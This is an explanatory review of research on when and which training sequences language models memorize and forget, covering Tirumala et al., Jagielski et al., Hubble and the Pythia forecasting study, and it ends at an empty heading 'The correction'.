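# When and which sequences language models memorize during training

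## How memorization is measured, and what Tirumala et al. found during training

A language model is a neural network trained to predict each token in a large body of text from the tokens before it. Tokens are words or pieces of words. The network makes predictions on one batch of text at a time, and after each batch an optimizer adjusts the network's parameters to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. One pass through the whole body of text is an epoch. During training, developers save copies of the network, called checkpoints, which let researchers later test what the model could do at that point.

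Most of what a model picks up in this way is general, such as grammar, style and common facts. Some of it is specific to a single passage, and a model will continue certain passages word for word when given the opening. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) estimated that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had memorized at least 1% of its training data. Verbatim recall can expose personal details or reproduce copyrighted works from the training text. How much this matters in practice is disputed. *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy in language models, argues that researchers have overstated the threat, especially for text that appears fewer than four times in the training data. An engineer who wants to keep a particular passage out of a model's output still needs to know when the model memorizes it, whether later training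 erases it, and whether a smaller model or an earlier checkpoint can help predict memorization.

### Two measures

Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization Without Overfitting*, work one token at a time. Each test case, or context, pairs a stretch of training text *s* with the token *y* that really comes next. The model *f* has memorized the context if its top choice after *s* is *y*. Over a set *C* of contexts, exact memorization is the share that passes:

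$$M(f)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{(s,y)\in C}\mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{argmax}f(s)=y\}$$

The term inside the sum is 1 when the model's top choice is right and 0 when it is wrong. Tirumala et al. acknowledge that M(f) is also the model's accuracy on the training set.

Extractability sets a harder test. Carlini and colleagues call a string extractable if the model produces it when given the *k* tokens that precede it in the training data, always choosing the likeliest next token. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, set *k* to 32 and looked at the 32 tokens that follow. A sequence is 32-extractable if all 32 match. They also defined a graded memorization score, where *S* is the true text and *G* the generated text:

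$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{32}\sum_{i=1}^{32}\mathbb{1}\{S_{32+i}=G_{32+i}\}$$

When M(f) is measured, the model always predicts from the true preceding text, whereas in extraction it continues from its own output, so an early error can make everything after it wrong.

If a model's top choice is right for every token of a 32-token continuation except the fifth, a house number, then M(f) over the continuation is 31/32, or about 0.97, but the sequence is not 32-extractable. Its memorization score depends on what the model generates after the mistake. The score is also 0.97 if the model returns to the original wording, but only 4/32, or 0.125, if the wrong number leads to text that never matches the original again. Across a whole corpus, a model with an M(f) of 0.9 would get 32 tokens in a row right only about 3% of the time if its errors were independent. Real errors are not independent, but Tirumala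 et al. found that the average unbroken run of memorized tokens was far below the average sequence length of 430 tokens, even when M(f) was high.

Much of the later research uses Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models all trained on about 300 billion tokens of public text in the same order, and each has 154 checkpoints (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, *Pythia*, 2023).

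Work on Pythia has also exposed a weakness in the all-or-nothing test, which is that one different token is enough to change whether a sequence counts as memorized. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, drew sequences from a published list of 32-extractable ones and could not reproduce around 10 to 20% of them. Only a small fraction of tokens differed, and the likely cause is small numerical differences in hardware and software.

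### Larger models need fewer passes

Tirumala and colleagues, at Meta AI, tracked memorization throughout training, whereas earlier studies had mostly examined finished models. They used models with 125 million, 355 million, 1.3 billion, 2.7 billion, 6.7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and two datasets. WikiText-103, drawn from Wikipedia, has about 103 million tokens, which makes it small enough to train on many times. The RoBERTa corpus has about 39 billion. They trained both causal models, which predict the next token, and masked models, which use the text on both sides to fill in blanks covering 15% of tokens.

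To compare how fast models memorize, Tirumala et al. defined T(N, τ) as the smallest number of times a model with N parameters must see each training example before M(f) reaches τ. If T(N, 0.9) is 20, the model needs 20 passes over the training data to predict 90% of training tokens correctly.

For causal models on WikiText-103, T(N, 0.9) falls steadily as N grows. Size hardly matters at a τ of 0.4, which every model reaches within the first few epochs. It matters more as τ rises, and near 0.95 the number of passes drops steeply with each increase in size. Tirumala and colleagues reran a subset of the models over a range of learning rates and found that at any fixed rate the larger ones still reached 90% in fewer passes, so the learning rate does not explain the effect of size.

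Masked models on WikiText-103 are a partial exception. At low thresholds, T(N, τ) does not fall steadily with size because smaller models memorize faster at first. Larger models then overtake them, and T(N, τ) falls with size again once τ passes a point between 0.6 and 0.7.

Repeated passes over the RoBERTa corpus were too expensive. There Tirumala and colleagues scored each batch at the end of the update that used it, and counted updates instead of passes. Larger models again needed fewer, for both causal and masked training and at every threshold tested. This evidence is weaker than the WikiText result, for two reasons:

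- On a first pass, the model has trained on most of the text in a batch only once, in the update just finished. A score taken at that moment reflects general skill at prediction as well as whatever that one update added. Tirumala and colleagues did check the batch score against M(f) and found that the two stayed close, but they did so on WikiText-103, where the text comes round again and again.
- The batches were not the same size. In the settings the paper lists, the 125M model processes half a million tokens per update and the 13B model two million, so fewer updates need not mean less text.

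The WikiText-103 result at high thresholds is stronger evidence of memorization. General language skill alone does not let a model correctly predict nine in ten tokens of unfamiliar prose, so an M(f) of 0.9 on the training set must involve considerable memorization of that text.

### Memorization before overfitting

One might expect a model that memorizes heavily to overfit, meaning that it keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other text. Tirumala et al. defined the start of overfitting as the first epoch in which perplexity rises on a validation set, which is text kept out of training. Perplexity is low when a model gives the true tokens high probability.

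They then measured M(f) on the training data just before that epoch and found that it generally increases with model size, for both causal and masked models. A larger model can therefore memorize more of its training text while its validation curve still looks healthy, so a developer who watches only that curve won't notice. The result also shows that overfitting can't fully explain why larger models memorize faster. Tirumala and colleagues left the full explanation open.

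### Nouns, numerals and document labels

To see which tokens a model memorizes first, Tirumala and colleagues labelled the words of WikiText-103 by part of speech and followed a 355M causal model through training. For each part of speech, they recorded how often the model predicted the right part of speech and how often it predicted the exact word. As expected, the model learned to predict the part of speech earlier than the exact word. On both measures, it learned nouns, proper nouns and numerals noticeably faster than verbs and adjectives. This is a privacy concern because sensitive records consist mostly of names and numbers.

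Tirumala et al. hypothesized that names and numbers act as unique identifiers for training examples. To test this, they put a document label containing a unique integer before every WikiText-103 example and trained a 125M model. Adding the integers to the vocabulary also added parameters, so they trained a control model with the larger vocabulary but no labels in the text. The larger vocabulary alone sped up memorization somewhat, which surprised them. Using the labels sped it up further, although M(f) no longer rose steadily over training.

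The experiment shows that a purpose-made label helps a small model, but not that rare words in ordinary text have the same effect. A later test suggests that rarity alone doesn't help. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) resumed training from Pythia checkpoints and inserted passages from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, both in their original form and with the tokens shuffled. Shuffled text is full of combinations that occur nowhere else, so if unusual combinations acted as identifiers, the models should have memorized it readily. Instead, they reproduced longer stretches of the original passages than of the shuffled ones, except for a 2.8B model at an early checkpoint. The two findings are compatible because a unique label may help a model find a passage whose wording it can already partly predict, while shuffled text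 gives it little it can predict.

### The forgetting experiment

The second half of the study asks what happens to text after the model has moved on. The procedure on WikiText-103 was as follows:

1. Take the validation set, which the model has never trained on, and treat it as one "special batch".
2. Load a checkpoint from partway through training and train it on the special batch once.
3. Resume normal training on the training set, without the special batch.
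4. Measure M(f) on the special batch as training continues.

M(f) drops quickly at first and then levels off. It changes by on the order of 0.01 per epoch in the first three epochs, and by at most on the order of 0.001 per epoch in the last three. Tirumala and colleagues define the forgetting baseline as the level where M(f) settles, and estimate it as the lowest value M(f) takes on the special batch. The baseline rises with every increase in model size, so they conclude that larger models forget less.

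They varied the procedure in three ways, all with the 125M model. Injecting the special batch at the 14th, 39th or 63rd epoch moved the baseline by only about 0.001. Injecting it several times before normal training resumed raised the baseline by on the order of 0.01, and more injections raised it further. Spreading the injections out, with ordinary training in between, had an effect of only about 0.001 whatever the spacing, so the model showed no benefit comparable to the known benefit of spaced practice for human memory.

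In the 1.3B model, perplexity on the special batch kept rising after M(f) had flattened, so the model was giving the true tokens less and less probability while still ranking about as many of them first. Forgetting can therefore continue by one measure after it has stopped by another. Privacy researchers measure forgetting by whether an attack can still detect that the model trained on an example.

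### How much of the baseline is memory

M(f) counts every token the model predicts correctly, whether or not the model memorized it. For example, a model can predict "America" after "the United States of" without having memorized the article. A model that had never trained on the validation set would score well above zero on it, and a larger model would score higher, because larger models are better at predicting text in general. The baseline would therefore rise with model size even if the models retained nothing from the special batch.

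Separating the two requires a control. If *f*₁ is a model that trained on the special batch once, and *f*₀ is the same model trained without it, the retained part is

$$M(f_1)-M(f_0)$$

with both terms measured on the special batch at the same point in training. Tirumala and colleagues report no such comparison. They leave to future work the question of which tokens make up the baseline and how far those tokens overlap with the training set.

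Tirumala et al. found that injecting the batch repeatedly raised the baseline within a single model size. General skill cannot easily explain this, since the runs differed only in how often the model trained on the batch, so the model does retain something of it. But the amount is around a hundredth of the tokens, and they measured it only in the smallest model. Their other results fit a baseline made largely of tokens the model could guess without memorizing them. The baseline barely changes with when the batch was injected, and rising perplexity is what any unseen text would show once a model starts to overfit. Huang et al. give another reason to expect little memorization from a single exposure. They inserted a passage once into the training of a 6.9B Pythia model, using batches of 128 sequences, and even at its best the model could reproduce only about 12 tokens of it on average.

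The claim that larger models forget less is still plausible, but the baseline curve does not establish it, because without the control we can't tell whether the retained part grows, stays level or shrinks as model size increases.

Carlini and colleagues controlled for guessing by giving prompts from the Pile, a large public text collection, both to GPT-Neo models trained on it and to GPT-2 models trained on different web text. The 1.3B GPT-Neo completed 40% of the passages exactly, against about 6% for a GPT-2 of similar size, and larger GPT-2 models did no better. Guessing therefore explains little of their result. However, their test required 50 correct tokens in a row, which a model is far less likely to guess than a single token.

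The correction matters more for single tokens. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, measures next-word accuracy on 37 famous texts, much as M(f) does, and computes a second version that subtracts the model's accuracy on obscure texts. Larger models were more accurate on all the texts, an effect that could raise the forgetting baseline. The correction is noisy because it uses only four obscure texts, so Nikolić keeps both versions.

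A control can also change which text appears to be memorized first. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model repeatedly on strings from an artificial language and tracked three strings of different frequency. With a fixed cutoff on the loss (the training error), the most frequent string counted as memorized at epoch 6 and the others at epochs 10 and 12. They then gave each string its own cutoff, the best loss a model achieves on that string without training on it. The order reversed, because frequent strings follow common patterns and are easy to predict even without training on them. Ghosh and colleagues classify Tirumala et al.'s measure as one that mixes learning with memorization.

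Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, make the same separation in bits. They measure unintended memorization as the number of bits saved by encoding a text with the trained model rather than with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. A model's correct answer to 2^100 does not count as unintended memorization if the reference model can also compute it.

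Extractability tests can also count text that a model didn't memorize. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) discusses a finding by Liu and colleagues that models sometimes complete passages verbatim that never appeared verbatim in their training data. Likely examples are licences, number sequences and other formulaic text. The problem is much smaller than for M(f), and a 32-token match is strong evidence of memorization, but it isn't proof.

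### Many passes over a small corpus

The WikiText-103 models were trained on the same 103 million tokens dozens of times. Pretraining on web text has usually involved far fewer passes. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens amount to less than one pass over the Pile, or about one and a half passes over the version with near-duplicates removed. In a run like that, a model encounters a passage again mainly because the data contains other copies of it. T(N, τ) therefore has no direct equivalent, and the number of copies plays much of the role that the number of epochs plays in Tirumala et al.'s experiments.

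However, training on the same data many times is becoming relevant again as developers run short of high-quality text. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) describes a shift from single-epoch training towards reusing carefully chosen data, and cites gains for Microsoft's Phi-4 from up to 12 epochs on synthetic text.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models also memorize faster outside Tirumala et al.'s setting. *Latent Taxonomies* (2026) found that they do when Pythia models continue training on new material, but Eichin and colleagues, using Pythia's original checkpoints, report results that contradict this finding.

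## Whether text seen early in training is forgotten

The forgetting baseline that Tirumala et al. measured is a level of accuracy, which is an incomplete guide to privacy. A model that can no longer reproduce a medical record may still give it a higher probability than similar records outside the training data, and an attacker can use that difference to show that the model was trained on the record. *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts an example as forgotten when an attack on it fails.

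### Attacks as a test of forgetting

Under this definition, a training algorithm $(\mathcal{A},\alpha,k)$-forgets an example if the attack $\mathcal{A}$ has a success rate of at most α when run *k* steps after the algorithm last used the example. For a yes-or-no guess with even odds, an α of 50% means the attacker does no better than chance. An example the model never memorized counts as forgotten immediately, so Jagielski and colleagues focused on examples that an attack could detect at first.

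One of their attacks is membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. The attacker usually looks at the loss, which is low when the model predicts the example well. Some examples have a low loss in any competent model, so stronger versions of the attack compare the loss with that of models trained without the example.

For models that generate text, they used canaries, which are artificial sequences that researchers plant in the training data. The researchers pick each canary at random from a large set *S* of possible ones. The attacker then ranks the whole set by the model's loss, and the exposure of canary *s* is

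$$\text{exposure}(s)=\log_2|S|-\log_2\text{rank}(s)$$

With 1,024 possible canaries, one that ranks first has an exposure of 10, one that ranks 256th has an exposure of 2, and one in the middle has an exposure of 1. Chance alone would therefore produce an exposure of about 1. Each extra bit of exposure halves the number of candidates an attacker must try to reach the right one.

There are two ways of planting the examples:

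- **POISON** mixes them into the training data from the start and removes them after a chosen step. It suits small datasets that the model passes over many times, and it imitates a model that trains on sensitive data first and is then fine-tuned on something else.
- **INJECT** trains on clean data up to a chosen step, updates the model on the planted examples, and then returns to clean data. It suits a single pass over a very large dataset.

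Both procedures compare the result with a second model that never trains on the planted examples.

### How fast the traces fade

The clearest result comes from speech recognition. Jagielski and colleagues trained a speech model on recordings of people reading aloud and added canaries, which were random strings of words spoken by a synthetic voice. The main test used 20 copies of each canary. They removed the canaries at step 50,000. Over the next 10,000 steps, exposure, a measure of how easy a canary is to guess, fell from 14.0 to 5.6, meaning a canary became about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps, exposure was roughly 2, only slightly above the level for canaries the model had never trained on.

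Their language model had 110 million parameters and made one pass over C4, a collection of web text, with near-duplicates removed. They injected the canaries, which were strings of random tokens, in a single batch with between 1 and 100 copies of each. Exposure reached about 2 and fell to the chance level of 1 within 10,000 of the run's 83,000 steps. An exposure of 2 only places a canary at the edge of the top quarter of candidates, so the model had barely memorized the canaries. The experiment shows that weak memorization can disappear within about an eighth of a training run, but it is weak evidence about whether a much larger model forgets text it can recite.

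Repetition slows forgetting. In an image classifier, the precision of membership inference took about 20,000 steps to fall below 70% for images injected ten times, but fell below that level within 200 steps for images injected once. Hard examples, which a fully trained model still predicts badly, were also forgotten more slowly than easy ones.

The learning rate sets the size of each update. Keeping it higher or lower throughout training had little effect on how fast the classifier forgot images, but a sudden cut mattered. When the learning rate fell tenfold at epoch 60, the classifier forgot images injected just before the cut much more slowly, because every later update was a tenth of the size of the one that had stored them. It forgot images injected just after the cut unusually fast, and the forgetting rate took about two epochs to return to normal.

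### Why the order of the data matters

Jagielski and colleagues attribute forgetting to randomness that the attacker doesn't know about. An attacker who knows the whole training set and the order of the batches can repeat the training run twice, once with the target example and once without, and see which result matches the real model. The two copies never become identical, because applying the same update to different parameters leaves them different. On a simple image classifier, this attack was still 97% accurate 95 epochs after the model had seen the example. The errors probably came from small, unavoidable variations in the hardware's calculations.

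For random data order they proved that forgetting does occur, on the much simpler task of estimating the mean of a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. Each step draws a random sample *x* and moves the estimate θ towards it, with learning rate η:

$$\theta_i=(1-2\eta)\,\theta_{i-1}+2\eta\,x_i$$

Two runs start from the same point. One takes its first step on an example *v* and the other on −*v*, and both then continue on fresh random samples. Each later step multiplies the gap left by that first step by 1 − 2η, while the samples add variation of their own, so the gap gradually disappears into the noise. After *k* steps, for any learning rate between 0 and 1/2,

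$$D_\beta(\theta_k^{+}\,\|\,\theta_k^{-})\le\frac{2\beta}{k}\,v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v$$

Here $D_\beta$ is the Rényi divergence of order β, which measures how far apart two distributions are and limits how well membership inference can work. Doubling the number of later steps halves the bound. The last factor is large when *v* is unusual for the distribution, which fits the finding that models forget outliers more slowly. For a fixed learning rate, the actual divergence shrinks exponentially, which is faster than 1/*k*. A neural network is far more complicated than this setting, so the theorem offers a possible explanation for the experiments but doesn't give a forgetting rate for a language model.

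Forgetting in this sense depends on what the attacker knows. An early example may still affect the final parameters even when every practical attack fails to detect it.

### Hubble: the same text at different points in training

A better test for language models is to insert the same natural text at different points in otherwise identical runs. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) did this with a family of open models that have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. The researchers randomly assigned book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions to appear in the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The texts with zero copies serve as a control group. The insertions make up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

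Six of the 1B models were trained to test the effect of timing, each on 100 billion tokens. Four received all the insertions within a single quarter of training, and the other two received them within the first or the second half. The model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training. The model that received them in the last quarter memorized more than a model with the same insertions spread over the whole run. In checkpoints saved every 2,000 steps, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose as the copies appeared in training, peaked after the last one, and then declined.

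Copies confined to a quarter of the run are also four times as dense as copies spread evenly, which could explain some of the last-quarter model's lead over the model with evenly spread copies. Density can't explain the difference between the first-quarter and last-quarter models, because it is the same in both.

Wei and colleagues recommend that developers place sensitive text early in training and dilute it in a larger corpus. They base the second recommendation on a comparison of 8B models that received identical insertions. On nearly every task, additional copies raised memorization less in the model trained on 500 billion tokens than in the one trained on 100 billion. Forgetting plausibly explains the difference, since copies in the larger corpus are about five times further apart, which gives the model longer to forget each one before it sees the next.

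### Sequences that reappear

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about text that a model sees only once. They studied Pythia-1B and Amber-7B, another open model with public training data and checkpoints. To exclude trivial patterns, they kept only sequences that a standard compression program barely shrinks, because they reasoned that sensitive information tends to be complex and rare. They gave the model 32 tokens and compared its next 64 with the original by edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. A single wrong token therefore made little difference.

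The edit distances went up and down between checkpoints but showed no trend. Increases were about as common as decreases, and the spread stayed constant, whereas a random walk's would have grown. Some sequences went from unrecognizable to nearly verbatim thousands of steps later, although the model had not trained on them again. Duan and colleagues call this latent memorization.

They suspected that, for these sequences, further training acts like random noise in the model's weights. If so, adding noise directly should also make the model reproduce them. They made many slightly perturbed copies of an early checkpoint and kept the best continuation from each set. This recovered sequences that later checkpoints would reproduce, but not ones that the model never memorized or had not yet seen. Sampling repeatedly from the unaltered model didn't work reliably. The hidden sequences also had a noticeably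 lower loss than the others, so a developer can look for them without altering the weights.

The comparison with unseen text is good evidence that the early checkpoint already held some trace of the hidden sequences. It is less certain that the trace came from a single exposure. The examples that Duan and colleagues print include an automated message from an Ubuntu chat channel and a blog's disclaimer about product claims. Text of both kinds circulates in many slightly different versions. The researchers repeated their analysis without sequences that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with other training text, but this filter would have missed shorter overlaps.

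Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, tested how much such overlaps matter. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted real e-mail addresses, each exactly once. After each tenth of the run, they gave the model 25,000 short prompts taken from web pages and searched its output for the addresses. Many addresses did not appear at the first checkpoint after the model trained on them but did appear at a later one. They call this assisted memorization. Late in training, it was about three times as common as memorization detected at that first checkpoint. They saw similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2B.

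Two experiments point to the text that came in between:

- For four addresses, they went back to the point where the model had first seen the address and continued with different data. The address became extractable in only about 36% of the trials, so it had not simply been waiting to emerge.
- For 177 cases of assisted memorization, they deleted the intervening text that contained names matching the address and retrained. Only 10 of the addresses still appeared.

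In the first experiment, swapping in other data was enough to suppress an address in nearly two thirds of the trials, so some of the 167 addresses in the second would probably have vanished after any change to the data. But 167 out of 177 is about 94%, which suggests that the matching names also played a substantial role. A model can also easily assemble an address from a first name, a surname and a common domain, and the study doesn't report how often the fine-tuned model produced equally plausible addresses that were absent from its training data.

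Overlapping text can explain why a model starts reproducing a sequence again at a particular time, but not why adding random noise to a checkpoint makes it reproduce the sequence before it has trained on the later text. Both effects could occur if an early exposure, perhaps helped by similar passages, leaves a trace too weak to show in the output, and later text on related names or phrases strengthens it.

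### Does position in training matter?

In the paper that introduced Pythia, Biderman and colleagues found no sign that the 12B model forgot text from early in training. If it had, the sequences it could recite at the end should have come mostly from late in training, but the number of 32-extractable sequences per batch closely fits a Poisson process, in which events occur at a constant average rate. The researchers still suggest putting sensitive text first, so that developers can notice any memorization before the run is over.

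Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, studied the Pythia models too and found that position has a considerable effect. They borrowed a method from economics, difference-in-differences. For a batch that the model trains on at step *g*, they estimate memorization at checkpoint *c* as

$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c(g)-\bar Y_{g-1}(g)\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\infty)-\bar Y_{g-1}(\infty)\big)$$

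where $\bar Y_c(g)$ is the average log-probability that checkpoint *c* gives to the batch, and ∞ stands for text kept out of training. The first bracket is the improvement on the batch since just before the model trained on it. The second is the improvement on unseen text over the same period, which removes the effect of general progress in language skill.

The two results need not conflict. Tests of exact 32-token recall mostly detect text that has many copies in the training data, and when those copies are scattered throughout the run, the position of any one of them hardly matters. The Poisson fit also holds for a model trained on deduplicated data, but that data still contains repeated boilerplate. By contrast, Lesci and colleagues detect small changes in the probability a model assigns to ordinary batches of text, most of which no model will ever reproduce verbatim.

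*The Impact of Training Order on Memorization and Forgetting* (Leybzon, 2024), a master's thesis, appears to support the opposite of Hubble's advice. It tested about 1.2 million sequences on 112 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Of the 26,423 sequences that could be extracted from the final model, half had first become extractable in the first 6% of training. Leybzon tentatively advises against putting sensitive text at the very beginning or end. But the thesis records when each sequence became extractable, not where it appeared in the data. If the order was random, the model had been trained on only a small part of its data by the 6% mark, so many of these sequences were extractable before the model was trained on them. They were probably templates or text with other copies in the data. More than half of the text the model reproduced was promotional,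 which fits this explanation.

### Where the disagreement comes from

How quickly text is forgotten depends partly on the kind of text. Later training data contains nothing like a string of random tokens, but names and stock phrases recur, which can reinforce the model's memory of earlier text. This would make Jagielski and colleagues' canaries be forgotten faster than e-mail addresses. It doesn't explain the Hubble results, where ordinary prose was forgotten too.

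The choice of sequences probably matters more to the difference between Wei and colleagues' results and those of Duan and colleagues. Wei and colleagues report results for all inserted texts with a given number of copies, while Duan and colleagues' claim concerns only the few sequences that were memorized at some point, and most of those they followed never were. An average can fall to the level of unseen text even if a few sequences stay memorized. Repeated text may also be more easily forgotten than the rare passages that a model does memorize, since Eichin and colleagues find that other training updates interfere more with repeated text.

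The observation periods also differ. Duan and colleagues first measured Pythia-1B at step 10,000, by which time much of any rapid early forgetting could already have happened, and last measured it at step 43,000 of about 143,000. Their flat trend therefore covers less than a third of the run. In a Hubble run, text from the first quarter could be forgotten over the remaining three quarters.

The conflict is also partly about what counts as forgetting. A latent memory looks forgotten if the test is whether the model can reproduce it. But membership inference could still detect it from its unusually low loss, so the model may not have forgotten it under Jagielski and colleagues' definition. They found a similar mismatch in their image classifier, where accuracy on the injected images had levelled off after 20,000 steps but membership inference still had a precision of about 70%.

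Model size can't explain why the Hubble and Pythia results differ, because both models compared have about a billion parameters. But the results may not carry over fully to larger models. Lesci and colleagues found that memorization was stronger and more persistent in larger Pythia models. Hubble's 500 billion training tokens included 64 copies of passages from little-read books. A simple loss-based attack on these passages scored 0.73 on the 1B model and 0.996 on the 8B model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An 8B model may therefore keep early text that a 1B model loses, but the timing experiment behind the advice to put sensitive text first used only 1B models.

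## Forecasting from smaller models and earlier checkpoints: the Pythia study

Biderman and colleagues consider an engineer about to train a model with billions of parameters on data that includes a few sequences the model must not memorize. The engineer wants a cheap test before paying for the full run. Deleting the sequences is not always possible, because filters for personal information miss some cases, and some text, such as copyrighted material, may be useful for training even though the model should not reproduce it. Placing sensitive text early in training may make the model less likely to recite it, and removing duplicates reduces memorization on average, but neither guarantees protection for a particular sequence.

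A forecast can fail in two ways. A false alarm leads the engineer to abandon a cheap trial model for no reason. A miss leads the engineer to pay for the full run and end up with a model that may leak the sequence. Because a miss costs far more, Biderman and colleagues care mainly about recall and accept low precision in exchange. If *A* is the set of sequences that the trial model memorized and *B* the set that the full model memorized, then

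$$\text{precision}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|B|}$$

### Using one model to forecast another

The study uses the Pythia models and counts a sequence as memorized if it is 32-extractable. It predicts that the full model will memorize exactly the sequences that a trial model memorized. The trial model is either a smaller model that has finished training or an earlier checkpoint of the full model.

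Pythia's training sequences are 2,049 tokens long, but Biderman and colleagues tested only the first 64 tokens of each. They also limited most experiments to seven checkpoints, saved after about 23, 44, 65, 85, 105, 126 and 146 million sequences. Running text through a model takes about a third of the compute of training on it, so running all the training data through seven checkpoints would have taken more compute than the training itself.

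Every trial model had high precision in predicting which sequences the 12B model would memorize, but most had low recall. The compute figures below are shares of the full 12B run's compute.

| Trial model | Cost | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M, fully trained | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 410M, fully trained | 3% | 0.940 | 0.401 |
| 1.4B, fully trained | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12B after 23 million sequences | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
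| 2.8B, fully trained | 23% | 0.909 | 0.658 |
| 12B after 44 million | 30% | 0.915 | 0.575 |
| 6.9B, fully trained | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12B after 85 million | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12B after 105 million | 72% | 0.916 | 0.809 |
| 12B after 126 million | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

Suppose the 12B model memorizes 1,000 sequences. Predictions from the 1.4B model correctly identify 554 of them and miss 446. At a precision of 0.926, they flag about 598 sequences in total, about 44 of them incorrectly.

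The 1.4B model's failure to recite a sequence is therefore only mildly reassuring. The 12B model memorized 1.62% of its training sequences, and the precision and recall figures imply that it memorized about 0.7% of those the 1.4B model could not recite. Testing with the 1.4B model thus cuts the average risk by a little more than half, using an eighth of the compute of the full run. For sequences the 70M model could not recite, the risk falls only to about 1.3%.

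The example also shows why recall is low. A model that flags 598 sequences can't catch more than 598 of the 1,000, and the 1.4B model came close to that limit. The 12B model memorizes nearly all the text that the 1.4B model does, so the smaller model's main weakness is that it memorizes less. A looser test, such as flagging every sequence with at least 20 of the 32 tokens correct, would catch more but also raise more false alarms, which is the trade the engineer wants. Biderman and colleagues tried only a stricter test, which required twice as many matching tokens and lowered the 1.4B model's recall to 0.497.

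### Comparing costs

The costs in the table come from a standard approximation for the compute needed to train a model:

$$C=6\times\text{parameters}\times\text{tokens}$$

All Pythia models trained on the same number of tokens, so fully training the 1.4B model takes 1.4/12 of the compute of the full run, or about 12%. A checkpoint has the full number of parameters but has trained on fewer tokens, so reaching the first one takes 23/146 of the compute, or about 16%.

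For similar compute, the smaller model has higher recall than the checkpoint of the larger one. The difference is clearest at 58% of the compute budget, where the 6.9B model has a recall of 0.795 and the 12B checkpoint has 0.711. However, developers can resume training from the checkpoint, so testing it adds little compute if they go ahead with the full run. Training the smaller model takes additional compute, though they may have a use for that model anyway.

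The checkpoint figures also cover less text, because Biderman and colleagues computed them only on the first 23 million sequences, which were all that the earliest checkpoint had trained on. They report no such limit for the smaller models, so recall figures for the two methods are not strictly comparable. A checkpoint can be used to forecast memorization only of text the model has already trained on, which is why the advice is to put sensitive sequences first.

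Even among those first 23 million sequences, half of what the final 12B model recites was not yet extractable at the first checkpoint. Forgetting was much rarer, with about 8% of what that checkpoint could recite no longer extractable at the end. Later copies in the data could explain much of the late memorization, but probably not all of it. When Biderman and colleagues repeated the test on a 12B model trained on deduplicated text, recall rose from 0.523 at the first checkpoint to 0.724 after 85 million sequences, before the model began its second pass over the data at about 101 million. Boilerplate that survived deduplication may have contributed to this rise, as may the latent memorization that Duan and colleagues describe.

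*LLM360* (2023), the paper that introduced Amber-7B, partially replicated this study. It sampled 1,000 sequences from each of 360 chunks of training data and scored them at ten checkpoints. More than 1% of the sequences were 32-extractable, and the results correlated strongly between checkpoints. An early checkpoint could still miss many memorized sequences despite this correlation, so the result doesn't establish that it would be a safe test. Amber's checkpoints also memorized the most recent data much more than older data, whereas the Biderman and colleagues paper that introduced Pythia found no effect of position. A trial run should therefore present sensitive text at the same point as the real run.

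### Irregular curves and "emergent" memorization

Scaling studies usually find that a quantity such as a model's loss follows a straight line when plotted against compute on logarithmic axes. Researchers can then extend the line from cheap models to expensive ones. Precision and recall did not behave this way. The precision of the partly trained 12B model departed sharply from the pattern of the smaller models, and the best choice of trial model for recall changed with the budget:

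- With very little compute, larger models that had trained only briefly had the higher recall.
- From about 1% of the full run's compute, models of different sizes did equally well for the same money.
- From about 10%, the smallest model that could use up the budget did best.

Their advice follows from the upper part of this range. An engineer who can use more than about 1% of the full run's compute should train the smallest model that uses all the available compute without exceeding the full run's number of tokens. With 12% of the compute for a 12B model, that means training a 1.4B model on all the data, with the sensitive sequences first. This is the best of the options they tested, but it still misses nearly half of the memorized sequences. Only the last checkpoint before the end of the full run reached a recall above 0.9, and getting there took 86% of the full run's compute.

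Researchers usually call an ability emergent when large models perform very differently from what the trend among smaller models would suggest. In their paper's title, Biderman and colleagues apply the word to text that a large model memorizes even though the behaviour of smaller models does not predict it. They concede that the parallel is inexact and call the behaviour "emergent" or "semi-emergent".

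The number of memorized sequences rises gradually with model size, with no sudden jump. Dividing recall by precision gives the size of the smaller model's memorized set relative to the 12B model's. This ratio is about 21% for the 70M model, 60% for the 1.4B model and 90% for the 6.9B model. Although the 6.9B model memorizes nearly as many sequences as the 12B model, it misses a fifth of the ones the 12B model memorizes. Some of those misses may be borderline cases, given how strict the 32-token test is.

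### The correction

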